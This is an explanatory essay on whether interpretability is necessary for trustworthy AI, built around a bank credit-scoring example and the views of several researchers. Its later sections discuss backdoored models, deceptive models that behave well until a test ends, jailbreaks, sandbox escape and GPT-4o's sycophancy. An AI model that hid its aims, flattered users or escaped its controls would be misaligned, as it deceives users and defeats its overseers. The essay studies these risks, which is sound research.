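# Why Interpretability Is Held to Be Central to Trustworthy AI, and Why Industry Lacks a General Framework for It

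## What interpretability and trustworthy AI mean

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how an AI model produces its outputs. The question arises mainly in machine learning, where an algorithm fits the model to examples and nobody writes the decision rules by hand. *Explainable AI* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dates research on interpretability to the mid-1970s, but it became a large field only when neural networks began to inform decisions about credit, medical treatment and bail.

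An explanation is a specific account, given to a particular person, of why a model produced an output or behaves as it does. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish the explanation, which is information a system supplies, from the understanding someone gains from it. The same page of figures may help a statistician understand a model but be no help to a customer. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends on who needs to understand it.

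The standard example in this literature is a bank's loan-approval model. The bank trains a neural network on past applications and their outcomes. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a public data set of this kind in its experiments, from the American credit-scoring company FICO. It holds 10,459 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines, each with 23 numerical predictors and one outcome. The outcome counts as bad if the customer fell 90 days or more behind at least once in the two years after opening the account, as slightly over half did. Once the network is trained, a bank employee enters a new applicant's figures and gets back a risk score, which the bank's own rules turn into an approval or a refusal.

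In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 16% of financial firms used AI to assess credit risk and another 19% planned to, according to Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*. In the next survey, from October 2026, 86% of 196 responding firms used AI for some purpose, up from 75%, though Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and questions had changed.

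### Why a trained network is opaque even to its makers

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a non-linear function, for instance one that turns every negative sum into zero. A modest network for the loan task, with 23 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, has 12,601 adjustable numbers, or parameters, which is more than the number of applications in the FICO data. Training starts the parameters at random values, then repeatedly compares the network's scores with what customers actually did and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

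The developers therefore know a lot about how the network was made but rather little about how it works. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, notes that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but usually not the final parameter values. They can print those values, but this is not much use because the parameters interact. How a given weight on income affects the score depends on the applicant's debts and on thousands of other weights, so the weight has no fixed meaning. Many deep networks also form internal representations of abstract properties, which do not map neatly onto individual parameters. Someone who knew every parameter might still lack the kind of knowledge needed to explain a refusal.

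Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that opacity is relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who does not know the elements that would explain its behaviour, and which elements those are depends on the person's task. The bank employee at the counter mostly needs to know what to type in and in what format. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt counts a model as a black box if the observer cannot access its internals, or can access them but finds them too complex to follow. A refused applicant usually faces both obstacles, while the bank's engineers face only the complexity.

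### Three families of methods

The most direct remedy for opacity is to build a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read its decision logic directly, as with a short rule list or a small decision tree. The training algorithm fits the model to data while limiting its complexity so that it stays readable. For the bank, the result might be a rule like "refuse if the applicant missed two payments last year and has used more than 80% of the available credit", which a loan officer could apply by hand. Whether such a model predicts as well as a neural network has to be determined case by case.

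Post-hoc methods take an opaque model that has already been trained and explain either its output for a particular case or its general behaviour. The most familiar kind is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for the output. The two dominant attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one near a single case, and SHAP, which averages how much each input changes the output across the possible combinations of the other inputs. Other post-hoc methods return similar past cases, or the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Others train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the opaque one across all cases.

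Post-hoc methods produce explanations through a separate procedure, so the explanations may not match what the model does. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. Mittelstadt advises treating an approximating model as a tool from which people can derive explanatory statements about the original, not as the explanation itself. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists inaccuracy, instability and the risk of misleading explanations among the limits of current techniques.

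Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal parts and the computations they carry out, much like reverse-engineering a compiled program. Researchers use the network's weights and its internal activity on many inputs to form a hypothesis about which parts compute what. They can test the hypothesis by switching those parts off or amplifying them. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits the internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each represents one concept. This work has developed around image and language models, and a bank with a small credit model would be unlikely to start with these methods.

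### Trusted and trustworthy

A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated purpose, whether or not people trust or use it. People may trust a bad loan model because its interface is polished, and staff may not use a good model because they dislike it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes this precise using contracts, which are explicit commitments about what a model will do. By its definition, a person trusts a model to keep a contract if they perceive the model as trustworthy in that respect and accept vulnerability to its actions, so someone who sees no risk is not trusting the model. One contract for the loan model might be that its scores rank applicants by their real chance of default, and another that it does not penalise people for being born abroad. A model can keep the first and break the second, so calling it "trustworthy" means little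 without stating the purpose. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls the full set of a system's contracts its "trustworthiness profile".

Under the 2020 definition, trust in a system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by making the model worse at keeping its contract and checking whether the trust changes. If a loan officer would keep accepting a model's scores after someone secretly scrambled them, the officer's trust does not depend on the model's quality.

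Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how dependable the system is. Suppose the loan model is right about nine in ten salaried applicants but only six in ten self-employed applicants. An officer with calibrated trust relies on the score for the salaried applicants and checks the others by hand. Calibrated and warranted trust usually go together, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when an officer arrives at the right level of reliance by luck. The distinction matters for judging explanations, because an explanation that makes people trust a model more helps them only if they trusted it too little before.

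### Interpretability in the official lists

Governments and standards bodies have tried to spell out what makes AI trustworthy, mostly by listing properties. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an independent expert group, set seven requirements:

- human oversight, with people left able to make informed decisions of their own
- technical robustness and safety
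- privacy and sound handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including access for people with disabilities
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability

The guidelines cover interpretability under transparency rather than listing it separately. They call for explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned". A stakeholder is anyone who needs an explanation for a purpose.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk-management framework now under revision, treats validity and reliability as the base. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

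The two lists differ in strictness. The European group says a trustworthy system should meet all its requirements, so a system that nobody can explain falls short. NIST treats only validity and reliability as necessary, and says that the full set rarely applies in every setting. It adds that the other properties are hard to verify in an opaque system, which is probably a stronger argument for interpretability than its inclusion on the list. Among the frameworks surveyed by Long and colleagues, Australia's from 2019 names both interpretability and transparency, while the 2020 principles of New Zealand and South Korea name only transparency.

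Sources use the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. NIST uses explainability for the mechanisms by which a system reached a decision (the "how") and interpretability for what the output means given the system's purpose (the "why"). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that IBM nearly reverses these meanings, using interpretability for a model's inner workings and explainability for the reasons for its output. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues* calls one component of the European transparency requirement "explainability", while Long and colleagues call the same component "interpretability". In the broad sense, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs, which covers both of NIST's terms.

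### Who asks what about a loan model

The people involved with the loan model need different things from it. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) work through a similar lending case in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*. Zednik has a version too, as do Tomsett and colleagues.

To improve the model, the developer needs to know where its predictions are uncertain, which internal variables drive its mistakes, and whether it has learned a coincidental pattern in the data. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story of a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather in the photographs. A credit model could rely on a similar coincidence and still score well on past records.

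A loan officer must decide whether to accept or override a recommendation on an application. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar earlier applicants who also got approval. The officer also needs to know how to interpret the score, for instance that 0.794 means a fairly high risk.

The refused applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal, and either which few changes would lead to a yes next time or what grounds there are for a challenge. Some legal systems give applicants a right to such reasons. The bank may not want to reveal too much because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, a lender could worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it.

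An auditor cares less about any one applicant than about the pattern across thousands. The auditor wants to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, and whether it complies with the law overall. Guidance from the international body of insurance supervisors, summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, accepts that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than customers do.

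No single explanation suits all four. A list of the three factors that counted most against one applicant could be perfectly faithful and still be almost useless to the auditor.

### Three separate claims

Complaints about the state of interpretability tend to run together three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that interpretability is necessary for trustworthiness. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) holds that uninterpretable models seriously threaten reliability, public trust and people's ability to contest decisions. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) calls interpretability essential but adds that trustworthiness also requires high accuracy and few errors. The claim also needs a limited scope, since Mittelstadt grants that interpretability may be irrelevant where mistakes do little harm.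 Taken literally, the claim is hard to defend, because a loan model that kept all its contracts would deserve reliance even if nobody understood it. The more plausible reading is that without interpretability people cannot establish that a model deserves reliance. *Trust in AI* (2022) denies that interpretability is necessary for trust and holds that black-box interaction, running the model on inputs and examining the outputs, is both necessary and sufficient.

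Another claim, an empirical one, is that most interpretability research is not used in practice. In 2019, Arya and colleagues described a gap between what society needs and what researchers were producing, which they attributed partly to the lack of a precise definition of an explanation. Six years later, Long and colleagues still found few well-developed use cases and relatively few patents.

The remaining claim is that industry lacks a general framework, meaning a shared set of definitions, selection rules, tests and procedures that applies across models, methods and industries. A company can use interpretability tools every day without having such a framework. It is also unclear whether companies want one based on understanding how models work internally. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants from regulated firms thought the traditional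 emphasis on a model's inner workings was untenable for increasingly complex AI, and wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. If they are right that testing can be relied on instead, the first claim is wrong, and the lack of a general framework for interpretability matters much less.

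## The case that trustworthy AI requires interpretability

Tests show how a model performed on the cases someone tried. Researchers who consider interpretability essential argue from what those tests leave out. They point to at least five different gaps, and their arguments vary considerably in strength. One or two come close to showing that interpretability is necessary for some purpose, while the others show that it helps.

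### Goals that nobody can write down in full

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made an early version of the case in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They start from requirements such as safety and fairness, which a company usually cannot test completely. A bank can measure how often its loan model predicts defaults correctly, but it cannot list every way the model might discriminate, so a model that passes all the bank's tests could still be unfair. If people can see the model's reasoning, they can judge whether it is sound, including on points nobody thought to test.

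Doshi-Velez and Kim call this problem incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason about it, but incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size. More data would reduce the uncertainty, but it would not add a missing requirement to the bank's list.

They describe five situations where this happens. In science, nobody can fully state what counts as knowledge. In ethics, people may not anticipate a bias. Researchers noticed gender bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of words) only after the fact. A system may also have the wrong objective, such as a clinical model that optimises cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Even two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case. And for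 safety, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. Even the small loan model would have 10²³ possible applicants if each of its 23 inputs could take only ten values, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three billion years.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think a system does not need explaining if its mistakes have no serious consequences or if people have studied and validated it thoroughly in real use. Their examples include postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The second example is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Duke University and the University of Maine, that interpretability is crucial for high-stakes decisions, since few decisions have higher stakes than avoiding a mid-air collision. On Doshi-Velez and Kim's account, high stakes create a need for explanation only when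 people's understanding of the problem is also incomplete.

So the argument shows that interpretability is useful, and its proponents claim little more, since they describe explanations as one of several ways to make gaps visible. They also note that researchers have formalised some notions of fairness and privacy and made progress on them without interpretability. The argument also assumes that the explanation is faithful and that people will recognise a fault when they see it.

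### Failures outside the test data

A model can make accurate predictions for a reason that will not last. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), describes a medical case from the 1990s. A project on cost-effective health care built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and the data yielded the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors considered these patients high-risk and treated them aggressively, so fewer of them died. The rule accurately described the hospital records, and further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed it, but using it to decide which patients could safely go home could have killed people.

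The general argument is that a model stays reliable only while the pattern behind its predictions holds, and that people who know the pattern can work out where it will break. Suppose the loan model rates heavy borrowing against a house as safe because house prices rose throughout the years in its data. The model would do well in tests on held-out applications from those years, but someone who could read the pattern would know that its predictions might fail if prices fell.

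*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from or suggest a principled fix. It notes that some failures, including invented facts, bias and brittleness to small malicious changes in the input, persist or get worse as models grow. It also argues that even a partial account of a failure's mechanism can rule out wrong hypotheses about its cause.

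In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses because they cannot fully limit its behaviour or possible errors, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Developers also discover jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, only by trying them. Amodei thinks that seeing a model's internals might let developers block jailbreaks systematically.

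None of this quite makes interpretability necessary. A doctor who suspected the asthma rule could have found it without looking inside the model, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. But someone has to suspect the rule first, and interpretability gives people a way to notice problems they weren't looking for. It becomes close to necessary when nobody can collect data from the new conditions in advance and the first mistakes would do too much harm for people to wait and learn from them. One example might be a credit model in use as an unprecedented financial crisis begins.

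### Challenging the reasoning as well as the result

People who want to dispute a decision that affects them need some account of how it was made. Nicolas Sanchez and Bin Yu develop this argument in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*. Contestability has traditionally meant that users can understand and challenge a model's predictions. Sanchez and Yu adopt a broader version from Bamberger, Mulligan and Wang, who want people to be able to challenge the whole system, including the model's reasoning and the value choices developers made when they designed and configured it. Sanchez and Yu call trustworthy interpretability "an indispensable avenue" for meeting these demands.

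A loan applicant who can challenge only the refusal is in a weak position. They can say they would have repaid, but nobody can check that without making the loan. If they learn that the model counted a foreign place of birth against them, they have a specific objection that the bank must answer. Sanchez and Yu mention teachers who wrongly accused non-native English speakers of misconduct because of AI tools. A student who gets only a score from a detector has little basis for contesting the accusation.

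This argument comes closest to showing that interpretability is necessary, almost by definition, because nobody can challenge reasoning they cannot access. But it assumes that a system must be contestable to count as trustworthy, which is a value judgement that a reader who cares only about accurate and non-discriminatory lending could reject. Many of the choices worth challenging are also made outside the network. For instance, anyone who reads the documentation of the FICO data can dispute its 90-day threshold for a bad account. An auditor can also find discrimination statistically, from the outcomes alone.

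Contestability also raises the standard that explanations must meet. Sanchez and Yu warn that fragile methods are counter-productive because they give people a false picture of the model's reasoning and a false sense of security. An applicant who spends months disputing a factor that the model never used is worse off than one who got no explanation. They therefore want to grade interpretation methods in five tiers of evidence.

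### Hidden aims and backdoors

The most ambitious argument concerns alignment, or whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended. A related worry is the backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. This worry predates today's language models. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) describes attacks that hide imperceptible changes inside a network to cause targeted errors, and cites such unexpected behaviour as a reason for needing explanations.

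Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a standard statistical bound puts its failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But the bound holds only for inputs that resemble the test inputs, and the person who planted the backdoor chooses the input that triggers it and needs only one. A dishonest engineer at the bank could make the model approve any application with one odd combination of figures, and with 10²³ combinations to search, a tester would almost certainly miss it.

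Hidden aims may be harder still, since a capable model might notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Amodei points out that developers can and do look for deceit by interacting with a model, but that its outward behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceitful. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. An honest model and a deceptive one that is biding its time could give identical answers on every test. Orgad and colleagues conclude that because alignment concerns what a model optimises for, "it cannot be fully established without interpretability".

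The argument has three premises: that a model's aims matter beyond its observed behaviour, that testing outputs cannot distinguish good aims from well-concealed bad ones, and that examining the internals can. The first two seem right for very capable systems, and they are enough to show that testing outputs cannot certify a model's aims. The claim that interpretability is necessary also requires the third premise and the further assumption that nothing else could justify relying on a system. That assumption is doubtful. Developers can limit the harm a hidden aim could cause by restricting what a system can do, and it might then be reasonable to rely on the system for a modest purpose without knowing its aims. Max Shen's *Trust in AI* rejects the conclusion altogether and treats running the model as sufficient.

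### Understanding that falls behind capability

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West argued in 2026 that the window for understanding AI is narrowing, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, and each cycle may improve performance while leaving people with less insight into how the result works. Horvitz and West want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, though not to understand every parameter. They think partial understanding is worth having if it lets people catch risks before they become too deeply embedded to undo.

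Amodei describes a similar race, with dates. In April 2025 he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would bet that within five to ten years interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, an "MRI for AI". Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. On most combinations of those dates, the powerful systems arrive before the tools to inspect them. Amodei considers it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

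If oversight means making informed decisions about a system, it requires some understanding of that system, but the argument does not establish what kind. Overseers might learn enough from careful testing and monitoring, with little knowledge of the network's internals. When AI systems design their successors, people also lose track of the development process, which even a perfect scan of the finished network would not fully reveal. The argument makes a stronger case for urgency than for interpretability in particular as the solution.

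### Showing that a danger is absent

The argument from alignment assumes that examining a model's internals can answer questions that testing its outputs cannot. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe something like this, including the strong claim that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda gives up that view. He accepts that a deceptive model could fake its outputs and that faking its internal processes seems much harder, but he objects that people hold black-box testing to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability.

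The main difficulty is proving that something is absent from a model. Researchers learn something important if they find a mechanism for deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could relax. Current tools are nowhere near these figures. Networks represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept across many units. Sparse autoencoders only partly untangle this arrangement, which is known as superposition. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic found roughly 3% of the model's concepts, or less.

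Nanda has other reasons for doubt. Researchers have no ground truth about what a network is doing, so they cannot easily measure their progress. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside the cleaner structure that researchers can describe. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to organise its computations so that interpretability tools cannot read them.

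One commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* suggested avoiding the problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, where any deception would have to be. Another commenter agreed in principle but thought that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. A deeper worry was that a reconstruction can carry over behaviour its makers never noticed, and that many rules that each make sense may combine into something that does not. Nobody can carry out the proposal yet, though it would probably help if they could.

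Nanda's own reply to the objection is to ask less of interpretability. He recommends combining several imperfect defences, one of which is examining a model's internals. Adding a defence helps only if it catches models that the others miss. Suppose that 100 models out of 1,000 have a hidden aim, that behavioural tests miss 30 of them, and that an internal check on its own would miss 40. If the two methods err independently, about 12 dangerous models get past both. If the internal check catches only models that the tests had already caught, 30 still get through and the check adds nothing. Even with independent errors and no false alarms, 12 of the 912 models that passed would be dangerous, which is a real improvement on testing alone but far from enough to certify a model as safe.

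Some internal methods are useful because they take little compute. A probe is a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity to recognise one known concept. It can run continuously and pass suspicious cases to a check that takes more compute. Other methods improve behavioural tests. Researchers can try to alter a model's internal activity so that it no longer treats the situation as a test, and then see whether it still behaves well. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work of this kind on a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering of the internal activity worked better than more complex methods. His team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective.

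Evidence from a model's internals might be more useful in commercial products than in experiments. Another commenter on Nanda's essay noted that companies work hard to make their models sound friendly, so a product's outputs may reveal less about it than a research model's do. Its internals could then be better evidence than its outputs.

If Nanda's objection and the argument of Orgad and colleagues are both right, nobody can currently certify the aims of a very capable model, because nobody can fully establish those aims without interpretability, and present interpretability cannot establish them either. Interpretability could still be necessary for certification in the long run, but no company can point to it as the reason its system is trustworthy today. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) extends the doubt to the controls around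 a model, given evidence that AI systems may break out of sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. It also raises the possibility that it is useful to know when an advanced system cannot be understood. A developer who took that seriously would have a reason to restrict or withhold the system.

### Potts's answers to sceptics

Other sceptics doubt that the research is worth doing. Christopher Potts of Stanford answers six of their positions in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Some think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living organisms, which biologists still try to explain. This somewhat understates the difficulty, because developers do not choose the final parameter values, and those are what need explaining.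 But researchers can measure and alter every unit in a network, which biologists cannot do with a brain.

Some engineers think that analysis is overrated and that it takes less effort to keep trying things. Potts compares them to structural engineers who say they can do without models of wind shear. He answers the complaint that interpretability is merely analysis by arguing that the best techniques also improve models, and that excluding those improvements defines the field too narrowly. He offers two examples to those who see no practical results. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that beat the best of its time. Later work on induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns in text, led to better designs for a different family of language models.

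Potts also considers the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's thesis that scaling up simple methods always beats building in human knowledge. He replies that insights from interpretability need not be hand-crafted rules. For example, researchers studied how language models keep track of word order, found the limits of the early scheme and replaced it with one that scaled to very long texts. Potts counts this as interpretability "in a broad sense", as he does informal study of how networks behave. This broad definition makes it easier to argue that the field is useful, but the argument gives less support to the specialised methods that sceptics usually have in mind.

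He finds the last objection the hardest to answer, and largely concedes that interpretability has not helped with safety. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, studying the model's internals played no part in detecting or fixing the problem. Orgad and colleagues do cite a more encouraging case, Anthropic's analysis of internal activity during a safety audit of Claude.

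Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on adversarial testing, with large teams of people and AI systems looking for weaknesses, and would base his near-term assessments on what they found. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and scenarios become more adversarial.

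## The case that tested behaviour is enough

Potts would rely on behavioural tests for now but expects them to start failing later. Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, thinks they are enough in principle. In *Trust in AI*, Shen argues that being able to run an AI system at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that interpretability is neither. Shen's everyday examples are doctors who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients who check their pulse after getting a pacemaker and gradually learn to trust it.

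### Trust as a contract

Shen treats an AI system as a function that turns input data into output data. The same input always gives the same output, as long as any random numbers the system uses count as part of the input. On this view AI is a tool with no moral agency, so trusting it depends on its ability and predictability, without the benevolence and integrity that matter when people trust each other. Shen mostly sets aside whether the people using the tool deserve trust, though a loan applicant might well accept that the bank's model works as advertised and still distrust the bank.

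Shen then gives the idea of a trust contract a formal definition, $C = (\mathcal{P}_{con}(X), \{\mathcal{T}^i_{con}\}, S_{con})$. For the loan model its parts might be:

- $\mathcal{P}_{con}(X)$, the contract data distribution, is the population of cases $X$ that the model has to handle, such as everyone who will apply to the bank next year.
- $\{\mathcal{T}^i_{con}\}$ is the set of contract tasks, numbered by $i$. Each is a measurement that a computer can make by running the model, such as the share of applicants whose decision changes when the bank alters only their recorded place of birth.
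- $S_{con}$ is the success test. It returns 1 if the measurements are good enough and 0 if they are not. Here it might return 1 if that share is below 1%.

The model's trustworthiness on this contract is then

$$P\left(S_{con}(f, \{\mathcal{T}^i_{con}\}, \mathcal{P}_{con}(X)) = 1 \mid \mathcal{B}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the available evidence about the model's behaviour, the vertical bar means "given", and the outer $P$ is the probability that the model passes. Shen calls this a subjective likelihood, so two people with different evidence can reasonably give the same model different scores.

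Shen calls each piece of evidence a behaviour certificate, which pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the model will do. Many certificates come from running the finished model on new data, but others come from its design. If the bank's developers never give the network an applicant's place of birth, they know without testing that changing the birthplace cannot change the decision. Shen grades certificates from 1 to 5 on correctness, relevance to the contract and understandability. A mathematical proof might get a 5 for correctness and a 1 for relevance.

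Interpretability can supply certificates too. In one of Shen's examples, researchers find that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by detecting spoons, and conclude that it will probably fail on sauce without a spoon. The finding matters for trust because it predicts behaviour. Most of Shen's argument depends on this claim, and anyone who wants to challenge the reasoning behind a decision for its own sake will reject it.

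### Why running the model is supposed to suffice

Shen then ranks how much access a person has to a model.

| Level | What the person can do | Loan example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Is unaware that the model exists | An applicant who assumes a clerk decides |
| 1 | Knows about the model but can run it only in a limited way | An applicant who has seen their own score |
| 2 | Can run the model at will but cannot see inside | A tester with a copy of the scoring software |
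| 3 | Can run the model and understand how it decides | An engineer with a short rule list |

The proof starts from the premise that judging whether a model meets a contract requires evidence about its behaviour on the contract's tasks and data. Someone at level 2 can run the model on any task and any data, so level 2 is sufficient. Level 3 adds only a view of the model's internals, so interpretability is not necessary.

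This follows from the definitions, but they assume that the tester has data from the right population and a contract that someone has managed to write down as a computation. The tester can run the software on any application but still doesn't know which applications will arrive next year. Shen acknowledges that level 2 is sufficient "in principle" but can take enormous effort in practice.

To show that interpretability is not sufficient, Shen imagines someone who can read a model but cannot run it. Programmers can trust a very short program after reading it, but they test long ones, and patients expect clinical trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work. Shen limits this claim to "many real problems" and accepts that reading is enough when the model and the contract are both simple. If a bank's five-line rule list never mentions place of birth, the bank can establish without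 testing that the example contract holds for every possible applicant. The paper's title therefore overstates the argument by calling black-box interaction necessary without qualification. Shen also notes that people who can interpret a model can almost always run it, so the practical question is how much interpretability adds to testing.

### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose the bank draws 300 past applications at random, changes the place of birth in each and runs the model again. None of the decisions changes. If the true share of applicants whose decision would change is $p$, the chance that 300 independent cases all pass is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

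$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

With no changed decisions in 300 tests, the bank can put the failure rate below about 1%. A single changed decision would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 tests with no failures.

Shen's trustworthiness score differs from this bound because it also depends on what the bank believed before the tests. If the bank had considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, it would now assign a probability of about 95% to the true rate being below 1%. Shen recommends starting with more pessimistic beliefs because models often learn shortcuts that work in training but fail elsewhere. Those beliefs would give a lower score.

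All of this holds only for applicants like the ones in the sample. Suppose the 300 were all salaried employees, and a fifth of next year's applicants will be self-employed people sent by a new broker. The tests put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate among salaried applicants. The bank tested no self-employed applicants, so their failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The rate across all of next year's applicants could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. Testing another million salaried applicants would only bring that down to about 20%.

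For this contract, the bank could invent self-employed applicants and run the model on them, although it would have to guess what realistic ones look like. That wouldn't work for a contract about predicting defaults, since invented applicants never repay or default. The bank would have to lend to real applicants and wait two years, the period the FICO data uses to define a bad account.

Shen acknowledges this problem and gives a medical example. Developers of early deep-learning models trained them on data from hospital A and wrongly concluded that they would work at hospital B, when the evidence supported a claim only about hospital A. Shen calls testing "estimation" when testers have samples from the contract population, and "inference" when they have to reason from other data. Estimation gives much stronger evidence, but inference is often needed in the cases people worry about most. Grote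 makes a similar point about opacity in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that it is a problem in medical models insofar as it undermines efforts to ensure that the models generalise or to help clinicians and models make good decisions together.

### What Shen concedes to interpretability

Interpretability can greatly reduce the data needed for testing. To show that the failure rate is below 1% in each of 50 groups of applicants, the bank would need 15,000 tests without a failure, more than there are records in the FICO data. Someone who understood the model might immediately see which kind of applicant would expose a flaw. Shen grants this advantage, and says that automated searches for such cases can struggle to keep them realistic.

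Shen also grants that interpretability helps when the contract is underspecified, since a person may see that a model is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates. But Shen thinks responsible developers should define the contract first and build the model to meet it. Doshi-Velez and Kim doubt that this is always possible, and I don't see how a formal argument could settle the matter, because it depends on how well people can anticipate what they will care about.

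Shen thinks interpretability is especially good at producing negative certificates, which show where a model will fail. But Shen also concedes that even dozens of findings that a model had learned "the right things" would not establish that it works. This fits well with Nanda's objection that interpretability struggles to show that a danger is absent. Shen adds that explanations themselves need checking, and that they can increase people's trust without good reason.

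An American bank also needs explanations to comply with the law, however good its model's test results are. Shen notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to identify the main factors behind a refusal of credit.

### Krishnan and London

Philosophers have defended similar views, including Maya Krishnan in a 2020 paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarised for a wider audience in *Against Interpretability*. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is hard to say whether any technical feature provides it. People also tend to want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they may overlook other ways to achieve those goals.

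Testing a system's behaviour seems to be enough for goals that people can measure from outcomes, such as avoiding discrimination. The argument is less convincing for contestability, where knowing the reasons is part of the goal.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although why it works is still uncertain. Trusting plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing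 deserves more weight than an explanation of how something works, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths.

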